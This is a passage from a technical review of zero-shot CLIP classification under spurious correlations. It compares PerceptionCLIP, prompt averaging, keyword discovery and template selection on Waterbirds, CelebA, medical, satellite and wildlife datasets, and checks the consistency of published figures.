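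PerceptionCLIP fails most clearly on ALIGN. Every group scored at least 47.5% with class-only prompts, but waterbirds on water scored only 31.6% with PerceptionCLIP. Its average accuracy was 54.39%, on a split where always answering "landbird" would get 76.8%. A bias towards one class can't explain this, because the average implies that at least 38% of landbirds were also misclassified. The added phrases help CLIP on this dataset, but they didn't help ALIGN, which has the same general design.

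On CelebA, the worst-group accuracies in the re-test and the original are closer than the gains. With RN50, Lu and colleagues got 80.22% using PerceptionCLIP, and An and colleagues got 80.44% using gender alone. With ViT-B/32, they got 76.46% and 76.70%, respectively. Yet one team found a fall of 2.4 points on ViT-B/32 and the other a rise of 0.9, because their class-only baselines differ by 3 points.

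Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also list PerceptionCLIP in their 2026 tables for both datasets, but their figures match those of Lu and colleagues to the second decimal. They evidently copied the figures, which therefore add no further evidence.

### Why the baselines disagree

Different teams get different results from class-only prompts, even though these prompts involve no list of contexts and no temperature. Papers that report class-only results on the same backbones include *Project-Probe-Aggregate (2025)*, which proposes a way to fine-tune CLIP, and *PRISM (2025)* and *SegDebias (2025)*, which propose ways to remove bias from it. The table compares worst-group accuracies.

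| Source | Waterbirds, RN50 | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, RN50 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues | 16.07 | 44.64 | 73.87 | 77.36 |
| Lu and colleagues | 35.36 | 31.93 | 69.69 | 73.35 |
| Ye and colleagues | 41.0 | 27.6 | 75.2 | 74.0 |
| *Project-Probe-Aggregate* | 54.2 | 26.5 | 55.0 | 27.0 |
| *PRISM* | – | 36.4 | – | 72.8 |
| *SegDebias* | – | 45.3 | – | 72.8 |

For RN50 on Waterbirds, the highest baseline worst-group accuracy is 38 points above the lowest, about twice the largest gain that An and colleagues report for PerceptionCLIP. For ViT-L/14 on CelebA, the gap between the highest and lowest baselines is 50 points.

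The choice of split accounts for some of this. The group is so small, at 56 birds, that An and colleagues' 44.64% for ViT-L/14 is just compatible with the 31.93% that Lu and colleagues found on the test split. But the choice of split can't explain the RN50 result. If CLIP got 9 of 56 birds right, its true accuracy on such birds is probably between 9% and 28%, well below 35%.

The models may also differ. Lu and colleagues took their weights from OpenCLIP, which offers versions of some backbones trained on different data, and they don't say which version they used. A ViT-L/14 trained on LAION's images has the same design as OpenAI's but different weights.

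Small differences in the class prompts probably matter most, because they can change which of the two classes scores higher. On CelebA, the worst-group accuracy of 27.0% comes with an average accuracy of 85.9%. About 85% of the people in CelebA's training split have dark hair, so a classifier that labeled nearly everyone dark-haired would get a similar average but do very badly on blond people. It looks as if the class prompt for dark hair scores a little too high for everyone, whatever their gender.

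The same effect makes PerceptionCLIP's own results harder to interpret. Adding a background phrase can shift every image's scores toward "landbird" or toward "waterbird", as it seems to have done on ViT-L/14 with the short list. If the original scores favored one class too much, almost any shift toward the other will raise worst-group accuracy. An and colleagues don't report a control that adds a constant to one class's score under class-only prompts, which would show how much of the gain such a shift reproduces. Lu and colleagues raise a related concern that methods that adjust only the text side may add randomness to the classification, which sometimes happens to help.

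Because the baselines vary so much, small gains are hard to trust, including most of those on CelebA. The drop on ViT-L/14 when the prompt names only gender is also doubtful, because 74.31% is below An and colleagues' unusually high baseline but above the other five. The two teams' CelebA results on ViT-B/32 are best read as showing no effect.

Three of the larger gains are better supported. ViT-B/32 improved on Waterbirds by 13 to 19 points with both of An and colleagues' lists and in the re-test. ViT-L/14 improved by 16 and 22 points in the two papers, though in the original paper only with the long list. RN50's worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose by 7 to 11 points across both papers, and its average accuracy also rose each time.

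## How much depends on the wording and on how the prompts are combined?

PerceptionCLIP is the most elaborate way of using texts that name both the class and the background. One simpler rule picks the class of the best-matching text, and another averages each class's texts over the backgrounds. In tests on Waterbirds with similar wording, the first rule sometimes does very badly, while the second does about as well as PerceptionCLIP or better on three of four models. The wording also matters, since changing a few words lowered PerceptionCLIP's worst-group accuracy by 36 points.

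### Keeping the best match

Lu and colleagues tested both simple rules. The table gives their worst-group accuracies.

| Dataset and model | Class-only | Group prompts | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, RN50 | 35.36 | 49.84 | 39.09 |
| Waterbirds, ViT-B/32 | 41.37 | 43.46 | 60.28 |
| Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | 31.93 | 10.44 | 64.17 |
| Waterbirds, ALIGN | 47.50 | 5.81 | 51.71 |
| CelebA, RN50 | 69.69 | 70.59 | 65.65 |
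| CelebA, ViT-B/32 | 78.89 | 74.90 | 78.12 |
| CelebA, ViT-L/14 | 73.35 | 68.94 | 76.67 |

Group prompts raised RN50's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 14 points, to the level of random guessing. They did little for ViT-B/32 and made the other two models much worse. On CelebA they lowered worst-group accuracy by about four points on both vision transformers.

In the two collapses on Waterbirds, the same four texts made ViT-L/14 miss waterbirds and ALIGN miss landbirds, so the wording alone does not determine which class a model misses. ViT-L/14's worst-group accuracy of 10.44% matches 67 correct out of the 642 waterbirds on one of the two backgrounds in the test split. ALIGN's 5.81% matches 131 correct out of the 2,255 landbirds on one background.

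(The average accuracies for this rule are hard to trust. If ALIGN got 2,124 landbirds wrong, it can have classified at most 63% of the test images correctly, yet the published average is 72.55%. Either that average weights the groups differently or one of the figures is wrong.)

Zhang and Ré had tried prompts of this kind, such as "a waterbird on a land background", in 2022. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 36.6% to 55.9% with RN50 but only from 25.7% to 27.4% with ViT-L/14. On CelebA, it fell from 74.0% to 70.8% with RN50 and rose from 62.1% to 72.4% with ViT-L/14. Group prompts help RN50 on Waterbirds in both papers. For the other three combinations of model and dataset that both tested, the prompts help in one paper and hurt in the other.

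Zhang and Ré saw far bigger gains on Living-17, a dataset of animal categories, where worst-group accuracy rose from 6.0% to 30.0% with RN50 and from 4.0% to 48.0% with ViT-L/14. But the groups in that dataset are kinds of animal within a class, such as gibbons and gorillas among the apes. A prompt that mentions gibbons describes the class more precisely, so these gains are weak evidence about the effect of naming a background.

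### Averaging over the backgrounds

Trager and colleagues call the averaged class vectors "ideal words" and originally tested them with ViT-L/14. On Waterbirds, using these vectors raised average accuracy from 84.4% to 88.0% and worst-group accuracy by 19 points. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 72.8% to 83.9% while average accuracy fell from 87.6% to 85.5%, which narrowed the gap between the two to 1.6 points.

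Lu and colleagues' re-test closely reproduced the Waterbirds result, even though the two teams' class-only baselines were 13 points apart. Accuracy was 64.17% in the worst group and 87.67% on average, compared with 64.6% and 88.0% originally. The match was weaker on CelebA, where worst-group accuracy rose by only 3 points, to 76.67%, and average accuracy rose instead of falling.

Averaging is also much safer than keeping the best match. On ViT-L/14, the two rules differ by 54 points on Waterbirds. The wording differed too, because Trager and colleagues put the sentence about the background first, but both sets of texts named the same two birds and two backgrounds. Averaging is probably safer because it cancels any advantage shared by all the texts about one background.

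Trager and colleagues applied both rules to the same texts, such as "an image of a [adjective] [object]", so the wording can't explain the differences between the rules. They used two datasets in which every image is labeled with an adjective and an object. On MIT-States, keeping the best-matching text gave the right object for 47.8% of images, and averaging over the adjectives gave it for 50.8%. A prompt with only the object scored 49.3%, so keeping the best match was worse than leaving the adjective out. On UT Zappos, a dataset of shoes, keeping the best match scored 55.7%, averaging scored 55.3%, and the prompt with only the object scored 51.0%. These are ordinary accuracies, and the differences between the two rules are small.

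In the re-test on Waterbirds, averaging scored higher than PerceptionCLIP, which weights the backgrounds separately for each picture, on three models: 60.28% against 59.78% on ViT-B/32, 64.17% against 54.12% on ViT-L/14, and 51.71% against 31.60% on ALIGN. PerceptionCLIP did better on RN50, with 48.21% against 39.09%. The comparison is loose, since most of the PerceptionCLIP figures seem to come from the training images and the others from the test images, but it gives no sign that inferring the background generally works better than averaging. On CelebA, PerceptionCLIP did better, mainly because it reached 80.22% on RN50, where averaging lowered worst-group accuracy to 65.65%.

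Neither group prompts nor averaging helped on the three specialised datasets Lu and colleagues tried, which contain skin lesions, chest X-rays and satellite images. On the skin lesions, group prompts cut worst-group accuracy from 42.21% to 12.13%, while averaging left it almost unchanged at 41.42%.

*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) also averages prompt embeddings, but to remove artistic style. It classifies images from several visual domains, such as sketches and clipart, using templates that include "a clipart of a {class}" and "a quickdraw of a {class}". The paper describes the average as a way to get the "true" object embedding. It scales the average back to length 1, which Trager and colleagues do not do.

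### Keywords from a classifier's mistakes

Both simple rules need a list of backgrounds, and somebody has to write it. Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, get the list from the mistakes of an image classifier. Their method, Bias-to-Text (B2T), has three steps:

1. Run a trained classifier on labelled validation images and collect the ones it gets wrong, class by class.
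2. Have a captioning model describe those images, and extract the words and short phrases that recur in the captions.
3. Check with CLIP whether each keyword fits the misclassified images better than the correctly classified ones.

The check in step 3 gives keyword $a$ a score,

$$s(a)=\frac{1}{|D_{\text{wrong}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{wrong}}}\langle\phi_I(x),\phi_T(a)\rangle-\frac{1}{|D_{\text{correct}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{correct}}}\langle\phi_I(x),\phi_T(a)\rangle,$$

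where $D_{\text{wrong}}$ and $D_{\text{correct}}$ are the wrongly and correctly classified images of one class. For waterbirds, "bamboo forest" scored 3.61 and "woods" 2.24 (apparently multiplied by 100), while "bird" scored −0.09 and "pond" −0.27. For landbirds, "seagull" and "beach" scored highest. For blond people, "man" scored 1.06 and "actress" −1.63. A high score thus tends to point to the rare groups, such as waterbirds in forests and blond men.

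Kim and colleagues then added every keyword on the list to every class name in CLIP's prompts and averaged the text embeddings of each class. This is the averaging rule with a different list of contexts. They used the RN50 backbone and compared keywords with positive scores, keywords with negative scores, and the plain names of the groups, such as "water" background.

| Added to the prompt | Waterbirds: worst group | Average | CelebA: worst group | Average |
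|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.3 | 72.7 | 76.2 | 85.2 |
| Plain group names | 53.7 | 78.0 | 76.7 | 87.0 |
| Negative keywords | 45.4 | 70.8 | 72.9 | 88.0 |
| Positive keywords | 61.7 | 76.9 | 80.0 | 87.2 |

Positive keywords raised worst-group accuracy by 11.4 points on Waterbirds and 3.8 on CelebA, compared with 3.4 and 0.5 for plain group names. Kim and colleagues suggest that the positive keywords help CLIP recognise the rare groups by describing them. This makes sense when the prompts are averaged, because the word "waterbird" alone probably implies water, and adding texts that put waterbirds among trees should weaken that implication. "Land" names the same background, but it is vaguer than "forest" or "woods", and people rarely use it in captions.

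Negative keywords fit the pictures that the classifier already gets right, so adding them should move the class text further towards the common groups. The CelebA results are consistent with this, as worst-group accuracy fell by 3.3 points and average accuracy rose by 2.8. But on Waterbirds, both fell.

The lists are hard to compare because they differ in length. The positive list for Waterbirds has about eighteen phrases, including "with a surfer", "with a kite" and the ungrammatical "is on flies", whereas the group names describe only two backgrounds. Averaging more texts can help whatever they describe, and there was no control with eighteen random phrases. The negative keywords also added texts to the average, but they lowered accuracy on the worst group. The meaning of the words therefore seems to matter, though it is unclear how much of the 11.4 points it explains.

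The method also needs class labels, so a user who has only class names and unlabelled images can't run it. The mistakes came from a ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way on each dataset, and finding them took the class labels of 1,199 validation images for Waterbirds and 19,867 for CelebA. Nobody had to label the backgrounds or suspect them in advance, which is an advantage over a hand-written list.

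### The same method with different phrases

Lu and colleagues also varied how the prompts described the background, while keeping the method and the backbone (ViT-B/32) the same. One version used only the attribute's label. Another put "A photo with a spurious feature" before the label, a phrase hardly anyone would write in a caption. The class-only prompts scored 41.37% in the worst group.

| Wording of the background | PerceptionCLIP: worst group | Averaging: worst group |
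|---|---|---|
| Phrases from the main test | 59.78 | 60.28 |
| Label alone | 23.37 | 61.99 |
| "A photo with a spurious feature", then the label | 46.20 | 60.44 |
| Mean | 43.12 | 60.90 |

With the label alone, PerceptionCLIP scored 18 points lower than prompts that don't mention the background. The spread is too large to be due to chance. All three results are consistent with the 184 images of landbirds on water in the training split, where they would be 110, 43 and 85 correct answers. Average accuracy also fell, from 82.50% with the main phrases to 61.54% with the label alone.

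A user who picked one of the three wordings at random could expect the mean result, which is 43% for PerceptionCLIP, hardly more than for class-only prompts, and 61% for averaging. With averaging, the best and worst wordings differ by less than two points. Three wordings from one team, tested on a single backbone, are a small sample, but they suggest that much of PerceptionCLIP's measured gain on Waterbirds depends on having found good phrases.

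It is hard to say what makes a phrase work well. The odd phrase about a spurious feature beat the bare label by 23 points, which suggests that PerceptionCLIP doesn't need texts that look like captions. Length doesn't explain it either, since An and colleagues' own phrases, "on land" and "on water", are hardly longer than a label and gave 66.07% on the same backbone.

Lu and colleagues tested different wordings in their own method, which uses texts about the background to adjust the image embeddings. They combined three templates with three levels of detail. On Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, very general words ("fluid" for water and "ground" for land) gave worst-group accuracies of 45.90% to 53.97%. The plain words "water" and "land" gave 60.62% to 63.77%, and averages over specific terms such as "lake" and "farmland" gave 59.56% to 65.26%. They recommend avoiding general terms and including a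 prefix such as "a photo with".

These figures clearly support the advice against general terms. They support the advice about prefixes less strongly, since leaving out "a photo with" lowered the result by only one point with the plain words. The prefix advice also doesn't carry over from one method to another. Using only the label severely hurt PerceptionCLIP's results but gave the best result of the three with averaging.

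### Choosing a template by how far it separates the classes

SAGE, the method of Ye and colleagues, chooses a template for each picture instead of naming the background. It uses whichever of CLIP's 80 standard templates has the highest separation score, which is the highest class score minus the lowest. Its weak point is that the reasoning behind this choice is inconsistent. Ye and colleagues prove that the model will favour the wrong class when a picture's background is associated with that class, but their proof assumes that the model gives the right class a probability near zero. They then argue that a template affected by the background brings the probabilities of the two classes close together, so a wide separation is a good sign. Under the proof's assumption, however, the probabilities are far apart, and the separation is wide even though the model favours the wrong class.

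SAGE picks the template with the largest separation between class scores, so it can pick one that misclassifies the image. Suppose one template scores a photo of a waterbird on land 26.4 for waterbird and 26.0 for landbird, while another scores it 25.5 and 27.5. SAGE picks the second template because its separation is 2.0 rather than 0.4, and so mislabels the bird as a landbird.

With two classes, the separation score of template $j$ is simply

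$$\sigma_j(x)=\big|\langle\phi_I(x),\,t_1^{\,j}-t_2^{\,j}\rangle\big|\;\le\;\lVert t_1^{\,j}-t_2^{\,j}\rVert,$$

where $t_1^{\,j}$ and $t_2^{\,j}$ are the embeddings of the two class texts. The limit on the right doesn't depend on the picture. A template that happens to put the two class texts far apart can therefore get high scores for all sorts of pictures. This seems to happen in practice. Ye and colleagues report that, within each dataset, the method overwhelmingly favours one template across all test images. On Waterbirds with ViT-B/32, it was "a bright photo of a [class]". SAGE may thus come close to choosing one template per dataset, even though it chooses afresh for every picture.

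The results are still fairly good. The table compares SAGE's worst-group accuracy with that of a plain prompt ("an image of landbird"), the average of all 80 templates, and a single random template (the mean of three runs).

| Dataset and model | Plain prompt | All 80 averaged | Random template | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, RN50 | 41.0 | 48.4 | 45.8 | 41.3 |
| Waterbirds, ViT-B/32 | 27.5 | 23.5 | 34.2 | 46.0 |
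| Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | 27.6 | 33.3 | 39.6 | 47.8 |
| Waterbirds, ALIGN | 50.0 | 46.1 | 46.6 | 47.0 |
| Waterbirds, AltCLIP | 37.2 | 29.6 | 34.1 | 42.6 |
| Waterbirds, mean | 36.7 | 36.2 | 40.1 | 44.9 |
| CelebA, mean | 75.3 | 73.2 | 74.9 | 80.6 |

On Waterbirds, SAGE gained 8.2 points on average over the plain prompt, but a random template gained 3.4, so part of the improvement comes from simply changing the prompt. SAGE did worse than a random template on RN50 and worse than the plain prompt on ALIGN, and no model reached 50% in its worst group. The CelebA result is more convincing because SAGE beat all three alternatives on all five models, and a random template did no better than the plain prompt.

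The table also shows that averaging the 80 templates did no better than the plain prompt in the worst group, which is unsurprising because the templates don't mention land or water. Averaging works well for average accuracy, giving the CLIP models in the table between 92.7% and 93.2% on Waterbirds. *Clipstral* (November 2026), a paper on a new embedding model, still describes averaging as standard practice and uses the same 80 templates for ImageNet.

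### Choosing words without labelled images

To classify images without labels, a user has to choose the class words, the context phrases, the rule for combining them and sometimes a temperature. Each choice can change worst-group accuracy by more than most of the gains these papers report. *Probabilistic Language-Image Pre-Training* (2024) says it is still unclear which templates help, and suggests that each class may need its own. For example, ferrets often appear in photos with their owners, so "a photo of my ferret" may suit them better than a text about an origami ferret.

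Some methods choose or weight templates without labels. *A Simple Zero-shot Prompt Weighting Technique to Improve Prompt Ensembling* (2023) scores every prompt in a large pool for the task at hand and gives more weight to those that score higher. *AutoCLIP* (2023) keeps the templates fixed, adjusts their weights for each image, and reports better accuracy across many datasets and models. Both methods aim to improve classification overall, but a prompt can do that and still classify a small group less accurately, as the negative keywords of Kim and colleagues did on CelebA.

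Many results that carry the name "zero-shot" used labels somewhere. The name usually means that nobody changed the model's weights, which is true of all the methods here. But choosing the best of several prompts by their accuracy is also a way of learning from labels, even if it sets only one number or one phrase. It matters which labels the choice used:

- Zhang and Ré tried several templates for each dataset and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation images. This takes labels for both class and group. Their test results are fair estimates, since the test images played no part in the choice, but a user without labels can't expect to match them.
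- Ye and colleagues tried SAGE with the best 1, 5, 20, 40 or 80 templates on Waterbirds and CelebA, and made 1 the default because it did best overall. They then report results with that default on the same two datasets. SAGE itself uses no labels, but this setting does. The effect is probably small, because 5 templates beat 1 only for RN50 on Waterbirds.
- An and colleagues chose PerceptionCLIP's temperature by its accuracy on the same images that they report results for, so those results are partly a best case.

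*Probabilistic Language-Image Pre-Training* reports a significant improvement in ordinary accuracy from weighting the templates with about five labelled images per class. Worst-group accuracy is much harder to tune, because measuring it to within 10 points takes about 100 images of the rare group. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training split, so a random sample with the same proportions would need about 8,600 labelled images to include 100 of them. Someone who already knows which group is rare can search for it directly, but this requires knowing what the spurious cue is.

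A user can check how much the wording matters without any labels by classifying the same pictures with two or three reasonable wordings and counting how many answers change. In the test of Lu and colleagues, PerceptionCLIP's average accuracy differed by 21 points between two wordings, so the predicted class must have changed for at least 21% of the pictures. If few answers change, the choice between those wordings hardly matters. If many do, averaging over the wordings is a reasonable precaution, but finding out which wording is most accurate requires labelled pictures.

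## When does conditioning on context fail?

A well-worded prompt doesn't help if CLIP misreads the background, if nobody thought to list the cue, or if captions rarely describe pictures of that kind. In natural photographs, the background may not be the main cause of the errors. When the context is a person's gender or race, there are reasons to object to the method even where it works.

### When CLIP misjudges the context

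On altered ImageNet images, CLIP recognised the alteration about 74% of the time, where guessing would be right half the time. How much harm such an error does depends on how the comparison between the classes changes with the context. With two backgrounds, PerceptionCLIP gives the class "waterbird" the probability

$$p(\text{waterbird}\mid x)=q\,p_{\text{land}}+(1-q)\,p_{\text{water}},$$

where $q$ is the inferred probability of land, and $p_{\text{land}}$ and $p_{\text{water}}$ are the probabilities of "waterbird" when every text names that background. If $p_{\text{land}}$ and $p_{\text{water}}$ are equal, a misjudged background changes nothing. The further apart they are, the more it matters.

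In the earlier invented example of a landbird on land, they are 0.35 and 0.82. The program then wrongly answers "waterbird" when $q$ drops below about 0.69. This can happen even when CLIP picks the right background, for example with a probability of 65%. In the example of a waterbird on land, however, mistaking the land for water would correct the answer.

Inferred contexts did as well as true ones in the ImageNet test of An and colleagues, perhaps partly because errors in inferring the context sometimes help. But that test also had no rare groups. Images of every class were equally likely to be foggy or flipped, so the object could not mislead CLIP about the alteration.

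Backgrounds are different, because the bird itself is a clue to the background. Suppose again that an image embedding is roughly a bird vector plus a background vector, and let $b_{\text{water}}$ and $b_{\text{land}}$ be the embeddings of texts about the two backgrounds. The lead of water over land is then

$$\langle v_{\text{bird}},\,b_{\text{water}}-b_{\text{land}}\rangle+\langle v_{\text{background}},\,b_{\text{water}}-b_{\text{land}}\rangle.$$

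A waterbird makes the first term positive, say 0.03. A dense forest might contribute −0.05 through the second term, and CLIP correctly infers land. A few trees in mist might contribute only −0.02, and CLIP wrongly infers water. A misty lake that contributes only 0.02 causes no error, because both terms are positive. Errors should therefore be most common in the groups where the bird and background don't match, which are the groups the method is supposed to help.

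Neither An and colleagues nor Lu and colleagues report how often CLIP infers the background correctly in each group, but Lu and colleagues' results can be used to estimate a minimum error rate for one group. Their method shifts each image embedding away from the text for its background, using either the true background or the one CLIP infers. On Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, worst-group accuracy is 78.8% with true backgrounds and 61.6% with inferred ones. The group that scored 61.6% with inferred backgrounds scored at least 78.8% with true ones, so at least 17% of its birds were classified correctly with true backgrounds but incorrectly with inferred ones. If the shift was about the same size in both cases, CLIP must have inferred the wrong background for at least those birds.

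The same reasoning gives at least 10% for ViT-B/32 and 19% for RN50. The accuracies also indicate the kind of bird, because those for the two vision transformers match whole numbers of landbirds in the test split but not of waterbirds, and the reverse is true for RN50. The birds are presumably landbirds on water for the transformers and waterbirds on land for RN50, as expected from the argument above, although the counts can't confirm the background.

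Lu and colleagues attribute most of their method's failures to wrongly inferred backgrounds, which shift the image the wrong way. Worst-group accuracy rose almost linearly with the accuracy of the inferred backgrounds. When they trained a small network on 1,000 images with labelled backgrounds and used its predictions instead, the method did nearly as well as with the true backgrounds. PerceptionCLIP depends on the same kind of inference but uses the inferred background differently, so these results don't show how much accuracy it would lose when the inference is wrong.

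On CelebA, inferring gender instead of using the true label lowered the performance of Lu and colleagues' method by at most 2.6 points, and by almost nothing on two of the three backbones. This is consistent with CelebA's images being portraits, which have little scenery to mislead the model. Gender is harder to infer in full scenes. Zaazou and Thomas placed men and women from a photo collection in kitchens and on construction sites, with all four combinations equally common in the test. CLIP ViT-B/16 identified gender correctly 71.4% of the time on average, but only 48.3% in the worst group, slightly below chance. SigLIP 2 averaged 71.3%, with 64.2% in its worst group. Gender is the class in this test and the setting is the spurious cue, but a program that infers gender as context has to make the same judgement. If it relies on the kitchen to decide that the person is a woman, conditioning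 on "female" carries the stereotype into the next step.

### Cues that nobody thought to list

PerceptionCLIP can use only the contexts on its list. Lu and colleagues show an example of their own method applied to a Waterbirds picture with a prominent watermark. The heatmap still highlighted the watermark when the text described a water background, but moved to the bird when the text was "a photo with a watermark". This example covers one picture and a different method, but PerceptionCLIP would have the same problem if its list contained only land and water.

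Some cues are also hard to describe in a prompt that CLIP can match to an image. Zaazou and Thomas mention medical models that associate a disease with a particular scanner or way of taking the image. A user could write "an X-ray from scanner B", but few captions mention the scanner, so the phrase probably wouldn't match anything in the image.

Language models can suggest candidate contexts, but GPT-4's suggestions for satellite images included useful, odd and forbidden ones. An and colleagues suspect this was because the captions they gave GPT-4 came from pictures that differed from those in the dataset. Searching for similar pictures by image instead of text might help.

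In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) check such suggestions against pictures for multimodal chat models, which answer questions about images in words. For each kind of object, GPT-4 proposes 32 things that often appear alongside it. An object detector then ranks the pictures by how clearly each thing is present. The researchers ask the chat model whether the object is present, and compare its answers for the pictures at the top and bottom of each ranking. They treat the cue with the largest difference as the strongest.

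For birds and the chat model LLaVA, the strongest cue for seeing birds that weren't there was a bird feeder. An and colleagues' list of eleven backgrounds for Waterbirds doesn't include feeders, and it isn't obvious that anyone would think to add them. (LLaVA is a different model, so CLIP need not share this weakness.)

The check can't show that a model relies on cues a detector can't easily find, such as sunlight, because the program discards them when they are suggested. It also needs pictures labeled for whether the object is present, which a user doing zero-shot classification may not have.

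A list of contexts also can't fix errors that have nothing to do with context. *From What to How* (2025) searches CLIP for components that contribute more than expected to confident predictions, and reports over 220 failures of four kinds. Only one kind involves spurious visual cues. The others involve words with two meanings, compound names such as "Egyptian cat", and text in the picture. Richer prompts made CLIP more robust, mostly against text in the picture.

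### Medical and satellite images

Lu and colleagues tested PerceptionCLIP on three specialised datasets:

- **Skin lesions.** The program decides whether a lesion is benign or malignant. The spurious cue is a coloured patch that appears in some pictures of benign lesions. The context prompts are "There exists a color patch" and "There exists no color patch".
- **Chest X-rays.** The program decides whether the patient has pneumonia, and the cue is the patient's gender. The prompts are "An X-ray image from a female" and the same for a male.
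- **Satellite images.** The program chooses among 62 types of place, such as airport, barn and zoo. The cue is the region of the world, with prompts such as "Over Europe". Here a group is a region, not a combination of class and region.

| Dataset | Class-only: worst group | Average | PerceptionCLIP: worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 42.21 | 70.21 | 41.55 | 52.74 |
| Chest X-rays | 44.83 | 61.81 | 48.84 | 56.87 |
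| Satellite images | 18.06 | 26.02 | 12.61 | 17.70 |

PerceptionCLIP lowered average accuracy on all three datasets and raised worst-group accuracy only on the X-rays. On skin lesions, the worst group hardly changed while the average fell by more than 17 points, almost to the level of random guessing. The gap between average and worst-group accuracy is misleading here too. It shrank on every dataset, but on skin lesions it went from 28 to 11 points mainly because the average fell.

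The gain on X-rays is too uncertain to count as a success. An accuracy of 44.83% corresponds to 13 correct answers out of 29, and among groups of fewer than 400 images, only those whose size is a multiple of 29 can produce it. The margin of error is about 18 points either way with 29 images, and still 8 points with 145. The 48.84% with PerceptionCLIP requires a group size that is a multiple of 43, at least below about 300 images. The two figures therefore probably belong to different groups, and accuracy in the original worst group may have changed by more or less than 4 points.

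For skin lesions and X-rays, Lu and colleagues used BiomedCLIP, a model trained on 15 million scientific image-text pairs, because a general CLIP model had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. The table's results for these tasks therefore come from a model trained on medical captions. A general CLIP model does so poorly on these tasks that naming the context has little chance of helping.

Several things could explain the poor results on skin lesions. The two context prompts differ only in the words "a" and "no". If the text encoder treats a sentence roughly as a bag of words, as An and colleagues suspect CLIP's does, the prompts' embeddings will be close together, and the model will struggle to tell which one fits the picture. The dataset also contains no malignant lesions with a patch, so a classifier that ignores patches loses a perfectly reliable sign that a lesion is benign. PerceptionCLIP assumes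 that malignant lesions with a patch are as common as any other combination of diagnosis and patch.

On satellite images, worst-region accuracy and average accuracy both fell by about 30% of their original values. PerceptionCLIP improved accuracy on EuroSAT's satellite images, so the view from above is not itself the obstacle. The contexts there described the condition and source of the image, which affect how the whole picture looks. The region of the world is harder to see in a photo of a car park. The region's name may also carry associations that favour a stereotype. One of the 62 classes is "impoverished settlement", and adding "over Africa" to every text could raise the score of that class more than the score of "golf course", so the effect of the shared words would not cancel out.

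### Photographs of wild animals

CounterAnimal, Wang and colleagues' dataset of real wildlife photographs, would be well suited to testing context prompts. The team collected the latest 300 to 800 photos of each animal from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife observations. They removed photos that were mislabelled, damaged or unclear, or that showed several kinds of animal, and sorted the rest by hand into 14 backgrounds, such as water, snow, sky and trees.

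To choose which backgrounds to compare, they ran a CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M with prompts that named only the class. They kept an animal if the model's accuracy differed by more than 5 points between backgrounds. Photos with the background where accuracy was highest became the easy group (7,174 photos), and those with the background where it was lowest became the hard group (5,926 photos). The model recognised 87.8% of vultures against the sky but only 41.8% of vultures in trees, and its accuracy on dung beetles fell from 56.9% on earth to 17.0% on a person's hand.

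Wang and colleagues' zero-shot tests used prompts that named only the class, so they don't show whether adding the background, as in "a photo of a vulture, in a tree", would help. In their closest experiment, they fine-tuned CLIP on images of objects on coloured backgrounds, with 80% of each class on its own colour. The captions named either the object alone or the object and the background colour. Neither kind of caption made CLIP noticeably more robust than ordinary fine-tuning without captions. This is evidence against the idea that captions mentioning the background teach CLIP to separate it from the object, but it doesn't test whether mentioning the background in a prompt helps an unchanged model.

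The dataset would also be harder for PerceptionCLIP than Waterbirds is. Its 14 backgrounds overlap, since "ground" and "earth" are nearly synonyms and "outdoor" fits almost every wildlife photo. A photo can also contain several backgrounds at once. Wang and colleagues left out photos whose background was difficult to label, but a user who wants to classify every photo can't leave any out.

Much of the drop may not come from the background. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* compares the drop on the original photos with the drop after isolating the animal from its surroundings. The drop is about 10 points in both cases for a ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp, a filtered collection of image-text pairs, and about 6 points in both cases for a larger model trained on another filtered collection. If removing the background doesn't reduce the drop, naming it in a prompt is unlikely to do so.

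*Concept Regions Matter* traces the errors to the angle of the photo, the size of the animal in it, and confusion between similar species. It proposes a benchmark, COVAR, which varies these factors systematically for each kind of object, and tests 18 versions of CLIP on it. Some of these factors could also go into prompts, as in "a photo of a vulture, seen from behind". But a user who assumes that the background causes the errors will put the wrong attributes in the prompt.

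### Telling a chat model about the cue

Multimodal chat models also rely on spurious cues, but a user can tell them not to, so they offer a different test of the same idea. Hosseini and colleagues found that Llama-3.2 recognised 96% of fire hydrants in street scenes but 83% in unusual places such as warehouses. When there was no hydrant in the picture, the model reported one seven times as often in street scenes as in random pictures.

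They tried several prompts on three models, Qwen2-VL, Llama-3.2 and LLaVA-1.6. In one, they told the model to focus on key details and avoid misleading background cues. In another, they asked it to describe the picture before answering, which is the closest to PerceptionCLIP's two steps. A third included GPT-4's list of likely cues for the object, and a fourth named only the strongest cue.

The table gives two measures. The recognition gap is the percentage of objects the model recognises when the cue is present, minus the percentage when it is absent. A false detection is a "yes" for an absent object in a picture that contains the cue.

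| Prompt | Recognition gap: Qwen2-VL | Llama-3.2 | LLaVA-1.6 | False detections: Qwen2-VL | Llama-3.2 | LLaVA-1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 6.2 | 10.4 | 6.2 | 9.5 | 11.0 | 12.5 |
| Warning about the background | 8.2 | 8.6 | 8.0 | 16.4 | 15.1 | 24.6 |
| Description first | 12.9 | 10.8 | 17.3 | 4.0 | 7.6 | 5.6 |
| List of likely cues | 10.6 | 10.1 | 13.6 | 5.5 | 4.8 | 11.1 |
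| Strongest cue only | 8.1 | 9.6 | 6.9 | 4.8 | 10.3 | 9.5 |

The general warning made all three models report more objects that weren't there. LLaVA's false detections nearly doubled, but its recognition of real objects also rose, from 91.4% to 99.2% when the cue was present. It seems to have become more likely to answer yes whether or not the object was there.

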